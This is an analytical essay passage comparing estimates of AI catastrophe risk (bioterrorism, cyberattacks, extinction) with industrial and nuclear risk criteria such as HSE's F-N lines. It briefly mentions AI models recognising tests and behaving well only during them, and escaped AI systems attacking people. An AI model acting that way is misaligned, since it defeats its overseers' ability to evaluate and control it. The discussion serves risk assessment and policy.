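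Under this rule, the acceptable risk grows with the industry, which answers the objection that a limit for one chemical plant is unfair to a technology that everyone uses. But revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that it may leave out fundamental scientific advances. Also, a company that doubled its prices and kept its customers would be allowed twice the risk.

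The cost of reducing risk also matters. A regulator could set a looser limit where safety measures are expensive, or follow the British approach and consider cost only for risks below an upper limit.

Finally, the regulator has to decide whether it would rather risk blocking a safe system with a strict limit or allowing a dangerous one with a lax limit. If estimates could be too low by a factor of 100, a cautious regulator who wanted the true risk to be below 10⁻⁸ would require an estimate below 10⁻¹⁰. A regulator more concerned about losing the system's benefits might accept an estimate of 10⁻⁸, knowing that the true risk could be 10⁻⁶.

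### Informing decisions or settling them

Koessler and colleagues advise against basing any decision solely on such a limit, at least until estimates of AI risk become more reliable. They would treat an estimate above the limit as a warning. The developer might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release, or it might have to run more tests with outside evaluators. Similarly, a company using the limit to choose its capability thresholds could leave a threshold unchanged even though the estimated risk was above the limit, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the capability was very beneficial.

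Setting a limit in advance still helps under this arrangement, because a company that estimates the risk first will be tempted to accept whatever the estimate turns out to be. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to split them among several assessors. For a biological attack, one group could estimate how much a model helps with getting the ingredients and another how much it helps with releasing the weapon, so that no group would know how its answer affected the total.

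However, a company can easily ignore a limit that only informs decisions. It could exceed the limit every year, notify its board and still release its models. British chemical plants face a firmer rule. HSE's figures are only guidelines, but an operator whose plant far exceeded them would have to explain why to a regulator as well as its own directors.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, is more reserved about using risk thresholds at this stage. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that such thresholds provide the most direct link between risk and the effect on society. It argues that aviation regulators can set them because they have records of past accidents and understand how aircraft fail. AI has hardly any such record, may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and interacts with society in ways that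 are hard to model.

The Forum suggests outcome-based thresholds, which it takes from Meta, as a possible compromise. Meta lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes how someone could use a model to cause each one, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" any of these scenarios. This is better than a list of dangerous capabilities because it starts from the harm. But it sets no limit on how probable the harm may be, and a model passes the test if a rival's model could enable the same harm.

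The Forum's argument about missing data applies more to estimating risk than to setting a limit. Regulators began to set limits on reactors before anyone had seen a nuclear accident kill thousands of people, and Kent proposed a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ without knowing the risk from a collider. A developer that can't show it meets a limit has still learned something important about how well it understands the risk.

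### What experts think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts whether they agreed with 98 statements about AI thresholds. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. About a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked for private companies. The table gives mean answers about risk thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

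| Statement | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, need different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a system | 1.22 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between those levels, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
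| Risk thresholds should draw on limits from other industries | 0.61 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

These experts supported something close to Britain's three regions and shared Koessler and colleagues' doubts about strict rules. That may partly reflect the survey's design. Schuett co-wrote the paper with Koessler, and many of the survey's statements follow its proposals. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge may have implied that they were.

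Participants leaned towards using industrial limits to justify limits for AI (mean 0.61), but agreed slightly more strongly that industrial limits may not be applicable to AI (mean 0.82). Someone could consistently hold both views by treating the industrial limits as a starting point that needs a lot of adjustment. The survey had no questions about how much adjustment would be needed, or what probability of a million deaths would be tolerable.

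Participants outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (mean 0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08). This indirect use of risk thresholds is the one Koessler and colleagues recommend most strongly, but the people who would have to implement it were the least convinced. They may know better than others how hard it would be, or they may not want the extra constraint.

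Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. They asked mainly about limits on computing power, what other thresholds would be useful and what developers should have to do after exceeding one. They did not ask how much risk people would accept, so the responses do not help in choosing a point on an F-N graph.

### Who may set the limit

Hardly anyone in the survey wanted companies to set the limits alone, and that statement had the lowest mean of all 98 (−1.43). A plan for companies to set them now and governments later scored only slightly higher (−1.03). Participants didn't want governments to decide alone either (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

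Campos and colleagues would have regulators set the thresholds through a democratic process, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration rather than Boeing decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen. A company receives most of the profit from a risky release but bears only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong, so it will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

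Competition makes this worse. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the head of every leading AI company would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, a company that voluntarily adopted a limit of 10⁻⁸ would either lose its position or abandon the limit. One chief executive told Russell that only governments could stop the race, but they probably wouldn't act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

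A national government also has a conflict of interest, because most of the people at risk live elsewhere. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if an American regulator accepted a one in 100 million yearly chance of extinction, about 79 of the 82 expected deaths a year would be abroad. The American share of the profits would be larger than its share of the deaths. Participants in the survey agreed that countries should harmonise their thresholds (mean 1.14), but international agreement would be slow and might settle on whatever the least cautious country would accept.

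Experts supported input from the general public less (0.66) than input from academic institutions (1.43). Some doubted that the public knows enough about the technology to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a catastrophe is, but how much risk to accept is a question about values, on which AI experts have no special authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals, although few Americans could have calculated the frequency of core damage. The experts gave more support to input from the people most affected by a risk (1.04), which would mean everyone in the case of extinction.

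Until a regulator acts, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own risk tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. A company could choose a lax figure and then cite its own document as proof of responsible behaviour. But a company that releases a model without a stated limit has also accepted some level of risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is closer to one in 100 or one in 100 million.

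## Plotting estimates of AI risk against the lines

AI companies don't state how much risk they accept, so anyone comparing AI with the industrial lines has to use forecasts, surveys and risk models. Most of these can't be plotted directly because they leave out the number of deaths, the yearly frequency or both.

### From a forecast to a point on the graph

The first step is to specify the death toll. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a disaster, requires anyone who states a probability of catastrophe to define the event, the setting, the period and the evidence. It also notes that people could permanently lose control of their future through gradual institutional change, without such a catastrophe. However bad that outcome would be, it might kill nobody, so it cannot be plotted on a graph of deaths.

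Forecasts of "more than 100,000 deaths" go on the graph at N = 100,000 without any adjustment, because F also counts larger events.

The second step is to convert a probability over several years into a yearly rate. If disasters happen at random at a steady rate r, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−rT). The chance of at least one is P = 1 − e^(−rT), so r = −ln(1 − P)/T. For a 10% chance over 25 years, −ln(0.9) is 0.105, and dividing by 25 gives 0.42% a year.

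| Probability over the whole period | Yearly rate over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.29% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 0.69% |

Dividing by the number of years gives nearly the same result as the formula for small probabilities, but not for large ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. Spread over a century, that is 9.2% a year by the formula but 1% by division.

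The steady rate is a strong assumption. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics paper, uses it to convert forecasts that run to 2100, turning a 30.1% chance of an event over 77 years into a 99.54% chance of avoiding it in any one year. The paper also describes a forecaster who expects a danger to last only until conditions change. If the whole of a 10% risk over the next 25 years fell within five of them, the rate in those five years would be 2.1% a year, five times the average. A yearly limit applies to every year, so the average could meet the limit even if the rate in those five years exceeded it.

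An annual rate also applies only to the period covered by the original estimate. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to about 1.05% a year for those ten years. If that rate continued for a century, the total chance would be 65%, which someone who believes the ten-year estimate might think absurd.

### Mismatched periods

People often compare the probability that AI ever causes "doom" with a yearly industrial limit. A 10% chance then looks 100,000 times as large as a limit of one in a million. Spread over a century, that 10% is about 0.1% a year, or about 1,000 times the limit.

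Comparing a total probability with a rate limit is a bigger mistake when the limit is per hour. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour, so 10% looks 100 million times too high. But a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.2×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 1,200 times the limit. That is still a bad result, especially since an aircraft carries a few hundred people and an AI catastrophe could affect eight billion.

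News reports sometimes accidentally change the period an estimate covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period correctly in the article, but the summary at the top has "this decade". That wording would shorten the period to little more than three years and raise the yearly rate from about 1% to about 3%.

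### What AI adds

The third step is to separate marginal risk from total risk. If an epidemic has a probability of 0.3% a year without a certain AI capability and 1.5% with it, the figure to compare with a limit on AI is the difference, 1.2% a year. For the industry as a whole, this step is unnecessary when the risk is human extinction caused by a runaway AI, because none of that risk would exist without AI.

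The baseline may become harder to measure. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers use AI more routinely. Researchers might then have to measure AI's contribution through trials that give AI to only some of the recruited participants.

### Epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people

Biological risk has one of the few forecasts that give both a death toll and a yearly probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that large language models had reached certain capabilities.

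The table shows the median expert's answers. The extended British line allows events with 100,000 or more deaths at a frequency of up to 10⁻⁷ a year. The last column uses HSE's official criterion, which is one in 5,000 a year for events with 50 or more deaths. This criterion needs no extrapolation because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts as an event with 50 or more deaths.

| Assumption | Forecast for the year | Added to the baseline | Added risk divided by the extended UK line | Added risk divided by HSE's official criterion |
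|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | | | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.2% | 120,000 | 60 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 0.95% | 95,000 | 48 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 5 |

The safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The fall to 0.4% is from 1.25%, the forecast for AI that helps non-experts, not from 1.5%.

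Even with safeguards, AI's added risk is far above the extended British line. If the line allowed 100 expected deaths a year instead of 0.01, the limit for 100,000 deaths would be 0.1% a year. The risk with safeguards would just meet this limit, and the risk without them would be nearly ten times the limit.

Subtracting the baseline gives only a rough estimate of marginal risk. The baseline already includes any help from AI that the experts expected attackers to have in 2028. And if AI did well on the virology test by early 2026, the experts might have inferred that AI was improving quickly in general, so the extra risk may not all be due to the test result.

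Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the experts' 1.5% estimate had become more relevant than their 0.3% estimate before the study was published.

By contrast, a later experiment found no evidence that language models helped novices complete core laboratory tasks. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others also with language models from summer 2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those with language models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

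In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would succeed, more than five times the actual figure.

The same people estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Of those who answered again after learning the results of the experiment, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median would be 0.7% if a future trial showed that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

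The forecasts varied much more than these medians suggest. In the first survey, a quarter of the 77 gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A total risk of 0.005% would meet HSE's official criterion but would still be 500 times the extended British line.

### A curve for attacks by individuals

A forecast for one death toll gives a single point on an F-N curve. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives enough detail to plot several. Its model covers only individuals or very small groups who deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It combines estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many of them the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

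Righetti estimates the probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He estimates that it would rise to about 1.05% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took further precautions. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

AI's added risk is therefore about 0.9% a year. Righetti's 90% range for the deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If we take this as the spread of possible outcomes, 95% of epidemics kill more than 100,000 people and 5% kill more than 10 million.

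| Deaths (N) | Risk added by AI, per year | Extended UK line, per year | Added risk divided by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 10⁻⁶ | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.86% | 10⁻⁷ | 86,000 |
| 10 million | 0.045% | 10⁻⁹ | 450,000 |

The curve falls more slowly than the line, so it exceeds the line by more at higher death tolls. If Righetti had published only the figure for 10,000 deaths, anyone who plotted it would have underestimated how far the risk exceeds the criterion.

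The right-hand end of the curve depends on how often epidemics become enormous. Righetti compares several estimates of the average death toll of epidemics, mostly based on past pandemics. Most are between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, so a few huge events account for much of the average.

Some models would give these events almost no probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a model from insurance in which harmful events happen at random and each does a random amount of damage. In the simplest version, the damage follows an exponential distribution. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the chance that an epidemic kills more than 100 million people is then only about 4×10⁻¹⁸, which is far too low given the historical record.

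The same model's estimates look much less severe against the individual limit. Righetti's central estimate is that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which is an individual risk of 1.5×10⁻⁶ in a population of 8.2 billion. That is slightly above the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. Even the top of his range for total deaths with AI, 305,000 a year, is only 3.7×10⁻⁵ per person, below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. AI would therefore be in the tolerable region on individual risk alone, so the case for calling it intolerable rests on the societal criterion.

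### Models of cyberattacks

The most detailed risk models for AI estimate money lost, not lives. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models at SaferAI, each for a different type of attack. They worked as follows:

1. They estimated four quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.
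2. They broke each attack into stages, such as getting into a network and running malicious software, and estimated the chance of success at each stage.
3. They asked how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two standard tests of hacking ability.
4. They combined the answers by drawing random values from the experts' ranges many times over, which gave a range for the expected yearly loss in dollars.

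Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates in step 3 for one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other risk models, Murray and colleagues had a language model answer as five different experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware model, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

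In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased expected losses, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses fell for espionage by the most capable attackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think these losses fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

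Their output can't go on an F-N graph, even with dollars converted into lives, because very different curves can have the same expected loss. An expected loss of $800 million a year could come from 800 attacks a year that each do $1 million of damage, or from one attack every 100 years that does $80 billion. But the models already contain the number of successful attacks and the damage from each, so the same method could produce a curve of frequency against financial loss.

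Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with one they proposed, which represents attackers, defences and AI capabilities as a network of linked probabilities and estimates the chance that an AI-enabled threat exceeds a set threshold. This estimate is closer to what a criterion line requires. But a standard network of this kind can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving their security after an attack, and experts have few past cases on which to base their probabilities.

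Both approaches are for dangers that people can break into steps. Jackson and colleagues find that research on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. The published figures for extinction are therefore mainly personal judgements.

### Estimates of human extinction

People in AI often state such a judgement as their "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the figure.

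AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the group's fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

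Respondents to the general question estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

This result is hard to plot because the general question had no end date and included outcomes that might kill nobody. If we treat the whole 10% as extinction and spread it over a century, the rate is 0.11% a year, or 0.05% if only half is extinction. The researchers who build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

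Hubinger's estimate is easier to use because it concerns literal extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a similar figure that week. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as calling a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

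Chief executives' figures tend to be vaguer. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Neither figure can be plotted on the graph, because Amodei's phrase doesn't specify a death toll and neither estimate is tied to a time period.

### Forecasters and researchers who expect much less

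Superforecasters have given much lower figures. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity up to 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the superforecasters' answers to infer a 0.9% chance of extinction from all causes except genetically engineered pandemics. AI is one of those causes, so their implied figure for AI is at most 0.9%, or about 0.012% a year.

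The table compares the estimates that specify a time period or can be assigned one. The extended British line allows an extinction risk of 1.2×10⁻¹² a year, and the more lenient end of Stuart Russell's range is 10⁻⁸ a year.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly rate | Divided by the extended UK line | Divided by Russell's 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% | Ten years | Over 1.05% | Over 8.6 billion | Over 1 million |
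| Hinton: 10% | Ten years | 1.05% | 8.6 billion | 1 million |
| AI Impacts median: 10%, including disempowerment | A century (assumed) | 0.11% | 860 million | 100,000 |
| Superforecasters: at most 0.9% | To 2100 | At most 0.012% | At most 96 million | At most 12,000 |

If the higher estimates are right, the risk can be judged excessive without the extended lines. As an individual risk, Hubinger's figure is over 100 times HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers in dangerous jobs. The survey's median, spread over a century, is ten times the limit for the public.

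The superforecasters' ceiling of 0.012% is close to the 0.01% limit for the public, and AI's actual share of that 0.012% could be much lower. As with epidemics, the verdict depends on whether one accepts a stricter criterion for mass deaths than for individual ones.

Other sceptics don't give a number. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now runs AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. Even a probability that low could exceed Russell's range. As an invented example, if a nuclear holocaust had a probability of one in 10,000 a year and an AI catastrophe were 1,000 times less likely, the probability of an AI catastrophe would be one in 10 million (10⁻⁷) a year, ten times Russell's more lenient limit.

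A sceptic's estimate of the chance of extinction over the next century meets Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ per year only if it is below about one in a million, and meets the extended British line only if it is below about one in eight billion. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% may reasonably call extinction very unlikely, but their estimate is 1,000 times what Russell's limit allows.

A sceptic can also object to the estimates themselves. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A forecast of extinction is hard to falsify in time to be useful. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, objects that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and environment,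 and that a mistake in any of them can ruin the attempt.

Xing's objection could justify a much lower probability for one of the ways AI might kill everyone. But the difficulty of that route would have to reduce the probability enormously to bring it under these limits. If there were a 10% chance that an AI system tried to kill everyone in the next century, its chance of success would have to be below about one in 100,000 to meet Russell's limit.

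### Pandemics and wars already exceed the lines

The two world wars, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and COVID-19 each killed more than ten million people. Four such disasters since 1900 is a frequency of about 3% a year. The extended British line sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ a year for an event of that size, so the actual frequency has been about 30 million times the limit.

The same is true of extinction, if one accepts the superforecasters' estimates. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives their median probability of extinction from natural pathogens by 2100 as 0.0018%, or about 2.3×10⁻⁷ a year. That is about 190,000 times the value on the extended line.

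Criterion lines limit the risk from one source, not the world's total, so they aren't absurd just because ordinary life already exceeds them. People who live near a chemical plant also die in traffic, in fires and of influenza, and HSE doesn't count those deaths against the plant. If it did, no plant could open. For the same reason, a graph that compares AI with a limit should include only the deaths that AI adds.

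An activity can therefore exceed its limit by an enormous factor and still add very little to the world's total risk. In Righetti's model, AI adds 0.045% a year to the risk of an epidemic with more than 10 million deaths. That is 450,000 times the extended line, but it would increase the frequency of disasters on that scale by only about 1.4%. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk would change the total much more. At 1.05% a year, it is about a third of the frequency of the four historical disasters, and extinction would kill everyone.

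AI could also prevent pandemics, and preventing one in every 70 disasters on that scale would cancel the increase in Righetti's model. HSE would not accept such a benefit as a defence for a chemical plant with an intolerable risk, because above the upper limit it considers benefits only in exceptional cases. Anyone who argues that AI is an exceptional case would have to show that its benefits depend on taking the risk. In the forecasts for epidemics, the median expert thought that safeguards would remove almost 90% of the risk AI added, which suggests that much of the risk is avoidable.

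## Judging whether a limit is met when the probability cannot be measured

AI has not caused a disaster on the scale these limits address, so nobody can find the frequency of such disasters by counting them. Because such events are so rare, their absence so far is only weak evidence for a developer's claim of safety.

### What a clean record can show

If a system has a probability p of failing in each of n independent trials, the probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 such trials, the upper bound is 1%.

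To show that a yearly limit is met, an accident-free record has to be about three times as long as the average time the limit allows between accidents.

| Limit | Frequency allowed, per year | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for 50 or more deaths | 2×10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
| American objective for core damage | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| Russell's more lenient limit for extinction | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
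| UK line, extended to extinction | 1.2×10⁻¹² | 2.5 trillion |

The operating records of similar plants can be combined. A thousand chemical plants would accumulate 15,000 years of operation in 15 years, and 400 reactors would accumulate 30,000 in 75 years. But there is only one world that AI could destroy, so each year adds a single trial.

A developer can run many more trials by testing individual queries. If 10 million test queries cause no harm, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 3×10⁻⁷ per query. At that rate, a service that answers a billion queries a day could still cause harm 300 times a day.

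The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a model may have less computing time, fewer attempts and worse tools in evaluations than in real use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and set "blocking thresholds" for it.

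### How nuclear engineers calculate rare accidents

Nuclear engineers can't wait 30,000 years to measure how often an accident happens, so they calculate its frequency from failures common enough to observe. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what could happen next.

In an invented example, a reactor loses its outside power supply once every ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the reactor loses all power 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ times a year. Confirming that figure by observing the reactor would take 300,000 years, but engineers can test a generator hundreds of times.

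The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. Suppose one power cut in 1,000 is caused by a flood that also disables both generators. The frequency of losing all power rises to about 1.1×10⁻⁴ a year, 11 times the first answer. If losing all power always damages the core, including the flood the engineers had overlooked moves the reactor from well within the American objective to slightly outside it.

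Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*, found that nuclear regulators generally agree on comparing the analyst's best estimate with the criterion. The Norwegian standard for offshore oil and gas also recommends the best estimate over a more cautious figure. If an existing reactor exceeds its criterion, the regulator usually expects the operator to find out why and fix the problem, not to shut down. Regulators are stricter with new reactors. Applying the criteria has still been useful because it has revealed weaknesses in designs and procedures, which operators then corrected.

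Calculated risks also change over time, mostly rising as analysts include more kinds of accident, update their data and add detail. A reactor could therefore pass one year and fail the next without any physical change. *Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bengtsson, Holmberg and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Swedish regulator, lists this as one difficulty in applying the criteria. It adds that authorities usually avoid strict numerical tests because the many uncertainties in the models make it hard for operators to demonstrate compliance.

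First estimates of AI risk could be too low for the same reason, though they can also be too high. Forecasters expected language models to help novices in the laboratory far more than they did in Active Site's experiment.

AI developers can measure some of the parts, such as how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, but not how many people want to start an epidemic or how likely an escaped AI system would be to attack anyone. There is almost no historical data on loss of control to put into the tree.

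### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability of a catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is 10⁻¹² a year, the bound Tegmark and Bostrom gave for particle accelerators. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe if it is. The first term of the formula is then about 10⁻¹² and the second 10⁻⁶, so the overall risk is about one in a million a year, a million times the calculated figure. For human extinction, that raises expected deaths from 0.008 to 8,200 a year.

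Ord and colleagues use a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹ in their example and get almost the same answer. In the table, both one-in-1,000 assumptions stay fixed and only the calculated risk changes.

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.0×10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |
| Zero | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |

The possibility of error adds little to a calculated risk of one in 1,000, but it accounts for nearly all of the risk when the calculated figure is far below one in a million. Even if a proof shows that a catastrophe is impossible, the possibility of error in the proof leaves the same risk of one in a million.

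A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true error rate is probably higher. Dar and colleagues' argument about the RHIC collider has around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

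Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Rechecking the arithmetic would have caught only the NASA error.

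The other assumption, a one in 1,000 risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to justify. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge fall. The right figure is the risk we would assign if we had never seen the argument. For a particle collider, that risk could be tiny, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is.

An annual risk of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic for AI. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, spread over a century, is about the same, although that answer also covers outcomes that kill nobody. If we use the superforecasters' ceiling of 0.012% a year instead, a safety argument with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw leaves a risk of 1.2×10⁻⁷ a year. That is 12 times Russell's more lenient limit and 100,000 times the extended British line.

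### Can a limit of 10⁻¹² mean anything?

A limit of 10⁻¹² may still be useful even if the chance of error raises every tiny estimate to around one in a million. No single argument could then show that a system meets the limit, but several independent arguments might. Three such arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would all be flawed only one time in a billion. If the risk in that case were one in 1,000, the overall risk would be 10⁻¹², just within the extended British line.

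Physicists have tried something like this for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A 2008 study used three arguments that it would not destroy the Earth by making black holes:

1. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. Cosmic rays should make the same black holes, with no visible harm. Those from the collider could be dangerous anyway only if black holes shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they can't do if they don't evaporate.
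3. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The arguments have to be independent, for the same reason as the backup generators. If one flaw in 100 affected all three arguments, they would fail together in about one case in 100,000, and the overall risk would be 10⁻⁸. An AI developer might argue that its model can't cause a disaster, shows no tendency to try, and couldn't get past the safeguards. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine all three claims.

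Uncertainty about a calculated risk of 10⁻¹² is a reason to raise the estimate, because almost any figure we might put in its place is higher. Some critics say that uncertainty gives no reason to raise an estimate, since the true figure could be lower as well as higher. That is true of an estimate of 50%.

Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one. This reply doesn't apply to advanced AI, because many researchers have described ways it could kill people.

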